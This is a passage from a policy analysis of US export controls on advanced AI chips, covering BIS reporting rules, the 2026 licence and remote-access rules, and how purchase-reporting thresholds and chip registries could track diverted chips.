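| AI Diffusion Rule, country cap | 790m TPP per country, 2025–27 | About 50,000 | BIS, when granting licences | Only if chips change country | Never enforced; rescinded |
| National validated end users | 4.27bn TPP per company per country, late 2026 | About 270,000 | Owner of the data centre | Yes, chips sold stop counting | Reportedly removed |
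| H200-class sales to China | Half of US shipments of the same product | Varies | Exporter | No, the cap counts first shipments | In force |
| Draft licensing tiers | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300 chips | About 3,800 and 760,000 | Buyer and, for the top tier, its government | Unsettled | Withdrawn |
| November 2026 rule, five countries | None | One controlled chip | Seller | Yes | In force |
| November 2026 rule, remote access | 12m TPP | About 760 | Seller, or data centre if its use changes | Yes | In force |

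### Reports on large computers and clusters

The oldest of these rules comes from an earlier worry about supercomputers. In 1997 Congress ordered the government to check on computers above a certain speed after they were exported to certain countries, including China. Ordinary personal computers passed that speed within a few years, and officials had to raise the threshold repeatedly.

In July 2026, the regulations still included a reporting duty from that period, according to eCFR's *High performance computers*. An exporter of a powerful enough computer must send BIS a written report by the end of the following month. The report includes the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number, and each machine's model and serial number. An investigator looking for a missing AI server would want roughly this information, but only the exporter has to report it. If the end user sells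 the computer a year later, nobody has to update the report.

The unit is also a poor fit for AI. It measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, while AI chips mostly use much shorter numbers. An H100 performs 64-bit operations at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also collects serial numbers for some goods that need no individual licence. Its *Special Reporting and Notification* requires a company that exports more than 100 thermal imaging cameras of a certain type to some friendly countries to report who received them, with the serial number of each camera that has one. The same part of the regulations requires some chip factories to report every quarter how many top-category AI chips they sold to each designer. The factories can leave out chips made for designers that BIS has already approved, and the reports cover sales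 made before the chips reach a server builder.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took a different approach and asked who held computing power. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, including where the cluster was. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast links between the machines. At 16 bits that is

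10^20 / (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order didn't specify a bit length, and at 8 bits about half as many chips would have been enough. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required US companies to report such clusters every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

Only a few companies could have reached this threshold in 2024. A reseller with 20 servers would have been well below it, and a cloud company that sold 5,000 old chips would have reported only a smaller total. The order would have helped officials monitor the largest AI developers, but it would have done very little to help anyone track individual chips.

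### The AI Diffusion Rule and approved data centres

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips by country. The United States and 18 close allies would have faced few limits, and arms-embargoed countries would have remained largely cut off. Most other countries would each have been capped at 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without those chips counting towards the country's cap. Thirty separate buyers using their full allowance would have brought in about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the cap allowed in three, so the cap's effectiveness would have depended heavily on whether the buyers really were separate.

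Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter that favours deregulation, Gayed (2026) argues that the caps pushed friendly governments towards suppliers outside the United States. Nobody enforced the caps, so there is no record of how well they would have limited diversion.

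The Diffusion Rule also expanded a programme for trusted data centres. BIS had created the data-centre version of its "validated end user" status in October 2024, and the rule split it into two types. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in many countries. They could keep no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

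Other companies could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time and came with a ceiling in TPP. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's text as of May 2026, this ceiling rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to just over 5 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). It applied to everything the company had installed in that country, not to its purchases.

Resale mattered because chips that a company lost, scrapped or sold no longer counted toward the limit. A company that sold 5,000 H100s regained room for another 79 million TPP. But without separate permission, it could move its chips only to another of its own approved sites.

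The reporting requirements went further than those in any other US chip rule. Twice a year the data centre had to send BIS its inventory and the chips' arrival dates, and a company with national status also had to list its customers. A second set of reports, due each February and August, had to list the chips at each facility, account for any that had failed, been moved or been resold, and identify the recipients of transferred chips. BIS could inspect the sites and the records. An official could therefore have compared this year's inventory with last year's and asked about any difference, at least until the chips reached an owner outside the programme.

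Gayed reports that BIS removed the data-centre programme in November 2026, although elsewhere in the same newsletter he mentions only its caps. The programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, so its original version could have survived the repeal. If the whole programme is gone, the United States has given up its only general requirement for data centres to keep chip inventories for BIS, just as it was growing more worried about diversion. Individual licences can still impose similar conditions.

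### H200 sales to China and the abandoned tiers

The cap in the January 2026 rule on China works quite differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips up to roughly the level of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 times that of the H100, and meet a separate limit on memory speed.

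Under the quantity limit, total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each batch, and the Chinese recipient must have procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

Even so, the permitted quantities are large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records released by a House committee, which cover Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026. If the cap applied to all of them and every chip was shipped, US customers would need to have received at least

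2 × 879,000 ≈ 1.76 million

chips of the same models. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", so they are evidence of what BIS was willing to allow and not of what China received. But if most of the chips were H200s, the approved total is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

The cap doesn't track chips after delivery. A chip that passes from its first Chinese owner to a second still counts only once towards the cap, and a smuggled chip doesn't count at all. Tracking depends on the licence conditions on later users and resale.

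In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported on a draft of a much broader plan. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fairly simple review, larger orders would have needed clearance in advance, and a company wanting more than 200,000 chips in one country would have needed commitments from that country's government. Each GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, because its 4-bit mode is very fast, so the 1,000-chip threshold was equivalent in TPP to about 3,800 H100s. Commerce withdrew the draft later that month. The draft resembled the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already abandoned, but it had larger allowances and left more room for bargaining.

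### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced all this with a narrower interim final rule on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect immediately and is opened to public comment afterwards. The Commerce Department had an unusually small role. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

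The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule has no small-order allowance, so one H100 can need a licence. It covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports, which makes it far more relevant to resale than the caps were.

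It doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the company exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips reports the transaction to BIS. Gayed says section 743.10 of the EAR requires these reports monthly, starting on 1 December 2026.

Suppose an American cloud company buys 1,000 servers for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The delivery needs no licence, but the exporter must report it. Two years later, the cloud company wants to sell 20 of the servers. It must report the sale itself if the buyer is the Malaysian branch of another American company, but it needs a licence to sell to a local reseller, even one with no connection to China.

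On paper this closes much of the gap in those five countries, because every lawful sale of a controlled chip should now produce either a licence application or a report. The reports will be more useful if they include serial numbers, as the old computer reports did, because BIS could then match a server's sale to its original delivery. From monthly totals, BIS could learn only how many chips had gone to each company.

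The exclusion also depends heavily on where the buyer is headquartered. Hao Global's Houston address did not stop its H100s from reaching China. BIS expects sellers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which should catch crude attempts to disguise where a buyer is based, but a small reseller may lack the means to check much beyond a company register.

Companies from the five countries have a fair complaint, because a Singaporean cloud company, however good its compliance, must now wait for a licence to buy chips that a nearby American rival can receive without one. Gayed presents the American companies' advantage as a reason to invest in American technology. The affected governments presumably see it as a reason to object, particularly as BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export-control status.

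### Renting out computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy an H100 could usually rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

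BIS reasoned that export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. If an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia and runs a program, the engineer receives the results, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS did not consider this an export of the chip, just as it did not consider letting someone use software on a US server without downloading it an export of the software. This was a sensible way to treat business computing in 2009, but it became a bigger problem once access to thousands of chips was most of what a company needed to train an advanced AI model.

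BIS has not simply declared that renting out a chip is an export. Instead, the new rule controls the chip according to what the data centre will do with it. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in Macau or Country Group D:5. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

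12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 95 servers with eight H100s each would reach the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips, since about 333 B200s would reach it and three racks with 72 GB300s each would exceed it. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and BIS will review applications case by case.

The knowledge standard therefore now requires a server builder selling to a Malaysian data centre to also ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Previously, the builder mainly asked who owned the data centre and whether the chips would stay there.

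#### Later changes of use

The rule treats a change in a data centre's customers as an in-country transfer, even if the operator doesn't buy, sell or move any chips. If a Malaysian operator installs 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence at that point.

Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale, so a data centre operator that buys used servers has the same duty as one that buys from Nvidia. Installing American chips in a foreign-made machine doesn't remove the duty, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.

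#### Linked data centres

Suppose an operator has 500 H100s at each of two sites and rents them all to one Chinese company. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they provide 15.8 million. BIS adds the two totals if the sites are "linked", meaning their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it points to the rule's main weakness, which is that an operator could run several independent sites and keep each below 12 million TPP. Customers would find these sites less convenient than one large cluster, especially for training a single model, but could still use them to run finished models or many smaller experiments.

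It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power used by all its Chinese customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, their combined use is above the threshold, but each company is far below it. Morrison Foerster describes the test using the plural "companies", while Wiley refers to computing power for "an entity". BIS's own explanation uses both the plural and the singular. Adding the customers' use together seems to fit the word "aggregate" better, but an operator that counted each company separately would have an argument.

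#### What a customer could do below the threshold

TPP measures speed, so the threshold puts no limit on how long a customer can use the chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer renting 757 H100s, just below the threshold, could use as much chip time in

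2,788,000 / 757 ≈ 3,680 hours

or about five months. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments. So the threshold should make it difficult to train a frontier model at a single site, but it leaves room for a good deal of serious AI work.

There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but the chips that run it can train a language model at other times. An outsider who counts the servers can't tell which job they are doing. The operator may not know either, since cloud companies generally avoid looking at what their customers run.

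#### The 90-day provision

Some data centres were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by the deadline is not enough, so operators depend partly on how quickly BIS works. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which means a growing cloud company will have trouble buying its next chips, but this threat is weaker for a company that already has all the chips it wants.

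Megaspeed's renting of Nvidia chips to Alibaba is an obvious example of what now needs a licence. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, more than a hundred times the threshold number, although we can't tell from this count how many of them Chinese customers were using.

Lawyers are more worried about what BIS says about earlier data-centre deployments. Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions "contestable". Companies relied on an opinion that BIS had confirmed in 2014 when they invested, and many will object if the agency now says some of those arrangements needed a licence all along. Their case is strong if they only rented out chips they had lawfully bought, but weaker if a Chinese customer in effect controlled the hardware, because supplying chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company already required a licence.

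BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues. Operators will probably ask for a higher threshold and a narrower definition of linked data centres. Supporters of tighter controls have reason to ask for a lower threshold, a broader definition and a limit on total use over time. Either way, BIS would need to see operators' customer records to know whether a data centre had exceeded the threshold, because neither an export filing nor a visit to the server room would show who was logged in.

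## How would a purchase reporting threshold work?

Under a purchase reporting threshold, a company would have to tell BIS about any deal above a set number of chips. It would not need permission, so lawful buyers would lose much less time than they do waiting for a licence, and BIS would still get a name and an address. The United States has no general rule like this for AI chips, but since November 2026 sellers have had to report some sales to American-owned buyers in five countries.

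The wording of a reporting threshold matters at least as much as the number, though the number gets most of the attention. If the rule covered only sales of more than 1,000 chips, a company could easily keep 2,400 chips out of the record by splitting the purchase into smaller sales. This would be harder, though still possible, if the rule counted all chips sold in a year.

### Chips, computing power or money

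A threshold set in dollars is the easiest kind to check, because the price is already on the invoice and investigators can compare it with the payment. It is also the easiest to distort, because affiliates can charge each other almost any price and used chips get cheaper while their computing power stays the same. If a new H100 costs $37,500, a $30 million threshold is equivalent to 800 new chips. If used H100s sell for a third of that price, a dealer could sell almost 2,400 without reporting anything.

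A threshold based on the number of chips avoids the price problem but treats an A100 and a GB300 alike, though the GB300 has about twelve times the total processing performance (TPP). A threshold in TPP handles mixed orders best. A thousand H100s have a total of 15.8 million TPP, the same as about 440 B200s or 264 GB300s. The report could list models and quantities, and BIS could calculate the TPP, which isn't marked on the box.

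Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as prices rise. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a threshold that the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so banks now have to report many ordinary transactions under a rule meant for unusual ones.

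A fixed TPP threshold would become stricter in the same way, since it takes fewer new chips to reach it each year. A fixed count would become looser. Under a 1,000-chip threshold, a buyer could purchase 999 B200s unreported, which have the computing power of about 2,270 H100s. Raising the TPP threshold to match the newest chip would leave more resales unreported. If BIS raised it from the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to that of 1,000 B200s, a dealer could sell more than 2,000 used H100s without reporting the sale, just as data centres began to retire them. BIS could avoid this by reviewing the thresholds regularly and keeping a lower one for resales than for new equipment.

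BIS could also work backwards from what a buyer could do with the chips. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) does this for large clusters. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, started from a training run of 10^26 operations, one of the levels at which the 2023 executive order required reports on AI models. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could finish that run in

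10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

The institute suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold than 10^20, since companies would report every quarter. A company would reach the lower threshold with about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits, instead of 101,000. At 10^19 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 116 days, a little over a quarter. Real training runs are slower because chips rarely reach their theoretical peak.

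### Who reports what, and when

A purchase order is the earliest event that could trigger a report, often months before any hardware arrives. But buyers cancel and change orders, so BIS would collect records of chips that nobody received. A report at delivery can include an address and serial numbers. Neither report covers later sales by the first buyer, so tracking those requires a separate duty to report resales. Under a duty to report holdings, the owner reports what it has on a particular date, whether or not it has bought or sold anything.

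Sellers are the obvious choice to file reports, at least at the top of the supply chain. Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluated a chip registration policy before the 2024 US election, noted that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. A reporting duty on manufacturers would therefore need only two or three American companies to comply, while a duty on resellers would cover a large and changing group of small firms.

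A bank that reports a customer's cash transaction usually has little to gain from hiding it. A chip resale may have no such third party, and the seller and buyer may both want to keep the sale secret. If each had to report separately, BIS could look for mismatches in case one of them lied, but the reports would match if both agreed on the same false story.

The reporting deadline determines whether BIS can stop a shipment or only investigate it later. A proposal by Grunewald and Fist would make reports due by the end of the month after the transfer. For the Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, reports would have been due on 31 May and 30 June, too late to stop any of the shipments. Requiring notice a week or two before a large foreign delivery would give BIS a chance to act, though it would need enough staff to read the notices in that time.

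The counting period matters because companies can divide a large deal into smaller ones to stay under the threshold. A total over any twelve consecutive months is better than a calendar-year total, which a dealer could keep low by selling 900 chips in December and another 900 in January. The rule also has to specify whether to total chips by seller or by buyer.

### Following 2,400 missing chips

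Suppose BIS requires a report of any single sale of at least 1,000 H100s. A US cloud company buys 5,000, and the seller reports the purchase. Over the next few months the cloud company sells 600 to each of four firms, which secretly have the same owner. None of these sales reaches the threshold, so BIS still has 5,000 chips on file for the cloud company:

5,000 − 4 × 600 = 2,600

The cloud company actually has 2,600 chips, and the hidden owner controls 2,400, enough to fill 300 eight-chip servers. The table shows what would happen if BIS added one rule at a time.

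| Added rule | All five companies in the US | Four buyers abroad | Cloud company abroad too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month total per buyer | Misses the sales | Misses them | Misses them |
| Twelve-month total per seller | Reveals them from the second sale | Still works | Depends on the seller's compliance |
| Aggregation by ownership | Works only if somebody identifies the owner | Usually harder | Usually harder |
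| Report of every resale | Reveals four sales of 600 | Still works | Depends on the seller's compliance |
| Report of holdings | Reveals that 2,400 chips have gone | Still works | Depends on the owner's compliance |

A running total for each buyer fails because no firm has bought more than 600 chips, so it would help only if one of them bought another 400 or more within the year. A running total for the seller works much better, because the second deal brings the cloud company's sales to 1,200. The rule would have to require details of all the sales in the total, including the first. A busy distributor, though, would pass 1,000 chips early in the year and would then, in effect, have to report every sale.

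Counting purchases by companies with the same owner together would address the problem directly, but it depends on information that the owner has tried to conceal. The United States recently gave up much of its own ability to get this information when the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring US companies to report their real owners to it. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the change exempted more than 99% of the entities previously covered. If four buyers were in four foreign countries, investigators would need company records from each country, and some of those records may not name the real owner.

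A duty to report every resale would apply even if nobody knew who owned the firms. BIS would receive four names and four addresses, and an analyst might notice that the firms shared a director or a delivery site. Under a duty to report holdings, BIS would see that the cloud company's stock had fallen from 5,000 to 2,600, but it would have to ask where the other 2,400 went. If the threshold for holdings were also 1,000, the four buyers wouldn't have to report theirs, because each has only 600.

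If the company had to report both resales and holdings, BIS could check one against the other:

opening stock + purchases − resales − scrapped or lost chips = closing stock

A company that left a resale out of its report would have to invent a loss of chips or overstate its closing stock. An inspector could, in principle, discover the overstatement.

If the four buyers were abroad, their purchases would still be reported as long as the cloud company is American and tells the truth. If the four foreign firms then sold to a broker in another country, they would have the duty to report that sale, and BIS would have the usual problem of forcing a company with nothing in the United States to comply. Investigators would still have the American cloud company's reports as their last reliable record, but it would be one sale out of date.

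### The CNAS notification proposal

In their 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that BIS could add to the EAR without new authority from Congress. A company would have to report ownership or location changes involving a foreign place or entity if the changes covered more than 100 items in any three-month period. The owner before the transfer would file the report, with a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, its new owner, the operator of its new site and whether anyone had declared it lost.

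The draft defines location and ownership changes broadly. Moving chips between two buildings of the same company counts as a location change, and a transfer between affiliates counts as an ownership change. A merger may also count as an ownership change if a new entity gains control of the chips. Loans and leases do not, though moving the leased hardware would still be a location change.

In the worked example, the cloud company would have to report each sale of 600 chips if the buyers were foreign. If all five companies were American and the chips stayed in the United States, it would have nothing to report. The draft rule would also not have covered Lenovo's domestic sale to Hao Global, a Houston shell company. The first reportable event would have been Hao Global's own export, which Hao Global itself would have had to report.

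The phrase "100 items" is ambiguous. The draft applies to export code 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies containing controlled chips, so an eight-chip server could count as one item. A hundred of those servers contain 800 chips, and a hundred Vera Rubin racks contain 7,200. The threshold seems intended to count individual devices, but a seller could count whole servers or racks instead. A TPP threshold would remove the ambiguity.

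If an item does mean a chip, the low limit and the rolling period make splitting expensive. A company could move at most 100 chips every three months without reporting, or 400 a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 was 280,000. To move that many below the limit, smugglers would need

280,000 / 400 = 700 companies

Smugglers could register 700 companies cheaply, but finding 700 sets of suppliers willing to sell to new companies would be much harder. They could also fail to report their purchases, but BIS could then penalise a company for the missing report without proving where the chips went or what the seller knew, which is often the hardest part of a diversion case.

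Existing reporting rules offer only a partial model. The draft copies the rule for thermal imaging cameras. Another section in the same part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR applies to exporters and "does not require reports for reexports". Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for compulsory reports on transfers between two foreign organisations and expected allies to object to American overreach. The November 2026 reporting condition is now a partial precedent, since Morrison Foerster notes that it also binds reexporters. However, it covers only sales to American-owned buyers, who are generally the least worrying.

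### Responses to the 2024 proposal

The Future of Life Institute supported BIS's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports on very large clusters but wanted it to cover purchases and sales as well. Under its plan, chip-makers would report large purchases and name the customer, and companies that already had to report clusters would also report significant chip sales. Data centres would report the type and number of chips they held.

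The institute warned that the largest AI companies would soon replace their chips with a new generation and probably sell the old ones, which would create "a large gap in enforcement for reporting". Its solution covers the first resale well, because the seller is a large American company. But the next seller might be a small dealer that has never owned a large cluster and therefore has no duty to report.

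The institute did not say how many chips would make a purchase "large" or a sale "significant". The CNAS draft is much more precise about transfers but leaves out purely domestic ones. Neither proposal has been tried, but combining them, with a higher threshold for domestic resales than for foreign ones, would have covered both the Hao Global purchase and the worked example.

### How many reports for how much computing power?

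A lower threshold covers more chips but produces more paperwork. The exact trade-off is unknown because no government or company has published the distribution of AI chip orders by size. Data on cash transaction reports provide a rough substitute. GAO calculated that adjusting the cash reporting threshold for inflation, which would have made it about 7.3 times as high in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

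Large transactions often follow a power law, in which the number above a threshold *T* falls in proportion to *T* raised to the power −*a*. The cash figures imply

a ≥ ln 10 / ln 7.288 ≈ 1.16

If chip orders follow the same pattern, with *a* = 1.16 and a smallest order of one eight-chip server, the share of chips in orders above a threshold of *T* chips would be (8/*T*)^0.16.

| Threshold per order | Number of reports (10,000-chip threshold = 1) | Share of chips covered |
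|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1 | 32% |
| 1,000 chips | 14 | 46% |
| 100 chips | 210 | 67% |
| 8 chips | 3,900 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of reports by about 14. The coverage figures for the higher thresholds are probably too low, because chip buying is very concentrated. Hyperscale customers supply about half of Nvidia's revenue, and most of their orders are presumably for tens of thousands of chips.

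A threshold that covers most chips may still miss the ones most likely to be diverted. The table does not distinguish between an order from Microsoft and one from a new company in Houston. Four of the twelve entries in Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions account for 95% of the computing power. This seems to favour a high threshold, although each entry is the total for a whole case, which may consist of many purchases, and reporters and prosecutors are most likely to find large cases.

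Grunewald and Fist collected press reports of single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and of typical monthly orders in the hundreds. A threshold of 1,000 chips per sale would cover those single deals but miss most of the monthly orders, while a threshold of 100 would cover most of both. For resales, a threshold in the low hundreds therefore looks considerably more useful than 1,000. With a threshold of 10,000, BIS would mostly learn about companies whose purchases it could already discover by asking Nvidia.

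### Lessons from cash and cold medicine

US law makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report, a practice called structuring. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty to it in 2015. After his bank asked about his $50,000 withdrawals, he switched to amounts below $10,000 and took out $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals. The smaller withdrawals avoided the automatic report but left a pattern in one bank's records. Four chip buyers dealing with four different sellers would not leave such a pattern in any one company's records.

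The law against structuring also caught people who were not its main targets. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring seizures and found that about nine in ten of the owners had earned their money legally. A ban on splitting chip sales would need to distinguish a company avoiding reports from one that sells old servers in batches as it retires them.

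GAO found that law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of cash reports, while the number filed rose by about 62% between the 2002 and 2023 fiscal years. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says that more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds were filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal 2025, most of them because of the amount of cash involved rather than any suspicion.

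People disagree about whether the reports are nevertheless worth having. According to the IRS, nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report on file, and 11.7% of investigations started directly from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Cato attributes the 11.7% to suspicious activity reports alone, and gives 9.2% for cash reports. On either reading, few investigations start from a cash report. The 67% figure is weaker evidence of the reports' usefulness than it seems, because people who handle a lot of cash are likely to have reports on file whether or not those reports help the investigator.

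Still, a report can be useful long after a company files it. An investigator who finds a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen could search old notifications for its serial number and learn who had it two years earlier, even if nobody read the notification when it arrived. This only works if the notifications are searchable. The CNAS draft has companies email spreadsheets, so BIS would have to put them in a database.

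Agencies also have to keep using the database. GAO found that searches of FinCEN's register of company owners by six law enforcement agencies in its pilot programme fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. Three of the agencies left the pilot. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and its own decision to exempt most companies. A chip database with large legal exemptions could also end up little used, because investigators have little reason to search records that probably don't include their suspect.

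The US controls on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that is also an ingredient of methamphetamine, are a closer parallel to the four firms. Since 2006, federal law has limited retail buyers to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and required them to show identification and sign a logbook. The number of illegal methamphetamine labs that police found fell until 2007 and then rose again. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office attributed the increase partly to a simpler production method and partly to "smurfing", in which members of a group each buy the legal amount and combine it.

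Several states linked the logbooks electronically, so that a shop could refuse a customer who had already reached the limit elsewhere. A group could still get around the limit by having each member buy separately. The review found that the tracking systems helped the police investigate cases but did not reduce the number of laboratories. A running total for each chip buyer would have the same weakness, because a buyer could split purchases among several companies, and setting up another company is easier than recruiting another person. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription for every purchase, and laboratory incidents there then fell. The equivalent for chips would be to require a licence for every sale, which would cause delays.

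The threshold could also vary with risk. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) recommended greater use of exemptions for known customers at a time when banks were filing more than 15 million cash reports a year. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may raise its thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer. FinCEN has lowered the threshold where it sees more risk. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

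BIS has already used this approach with chip factories. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), sought better reporting on transactions with newer customers that might pose a greater risk of diversion. For chip sales, BIS could require reports above 1,000 chips for established buyers and above 100 for new ones. But no buyer should be completely exempt because of a long relationship or large orders, as Company-1's purchases in the Super Micro case show.

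### Cost, confidentiality and privacy

Grunewald and Fist expect a notification rule to cost little. Large sellers probably track the necessary information already and could automate the reports, while small distributors sell few enough chips to report by hand. This is plausible for a company selling new servers, but a used-equipment broker may have to open every machine in a reportable sale to find the accelerators' serial numbers.

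Banks' experience suggests that the design of the form matters a lot. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, complains that writing the narrative in a suspicious activity report takes a lot of time, and that law enforcement gives little feedback on whether the reports are useful. A chip report could omit the narrative, since model, quantity, serial numbers, parties and addresses are all short fields. GAO's recommendations for cash reports included removing burdensome fields that investigators rarely use, simplifying aggregation and setting goals for measuring usefulness, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). BIS could adopt all of these from the start and set an expiry date so that the rule would lapse if nobody used the data.

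Reporting would also create work for BIS. In the illustration above, a threshold of 100 chips produces about 14 times as many reports as one of 1,000, and staff would have to chase late filers, correct errors and follow up mismatches. Officers could not visit every buyer that looked odd, but automatic matching would help them choose which ones to visit.

Companies have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because a rival that knew how many chips a cloud company had ordered, and for which site, could work out much of that company's expansion plan. US export law generally protects the information in licence applications from public disclosure, and BIS could protect notifications the same way. The protection isn't complete, since a House committee released records of chip approvals for China in 2026. BIS could reduce the damage from any leak by limiting searches to named investigators,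 logging each search and publishing only totals.

Those safeguards should be in place before data collection begins. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that about two years after the Treasury began collecting company ownership information, it was still developing some of its oversight policies against unauthorised use. A chip database would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, because it would list the locations of many of the world's most powerful computers.

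Privacy is a weaker objection to reporting chip purchases than to reporting cash transactions. Many ordinary people handle $10,000 in a day, but hardly any buy 100 AI chips, which would cost several million dollars new. The objection is stronger if the rule covers every resale, since a student selling one old accelerator would then have to give the government the buyer's name and address. A modest minimum quantity, counted over a year, would exempt nearly all such sales with little loss of coverage.

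FinCEN recently withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to include cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The withdrawal shows that lower thresholds can be politically difficult even when the government already collects similar data. Opposition to a chip rule would probably come less from individuals than from foreign companies and governments that don't want the US government to know what is in their data centres. Convergence Analysis argues that registration would not restrict anyone by itself but would make later limits on computing power easier to enforce. A foreign cloud company might reasonably oppose reporting for that reason.

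## Could a registry follow each chip from owner to owner?

A chip registry would keep an entry for each chip, listing its present owner and every transfer since it left the factory, whereas a purchase report describes only one deal. An investigator could look up a smuggled chip and see who was supposed to have it. No government appears to run such a registry for AI chips, but researchers have published several designs since 2023. These differ mostly in who would run the registry and how it would bind owners abroad.

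### The life of an entry

The 20 servers in the Malaysian reseller's sale to Thailand contain 160 H100s, which would have 160 separate entries.

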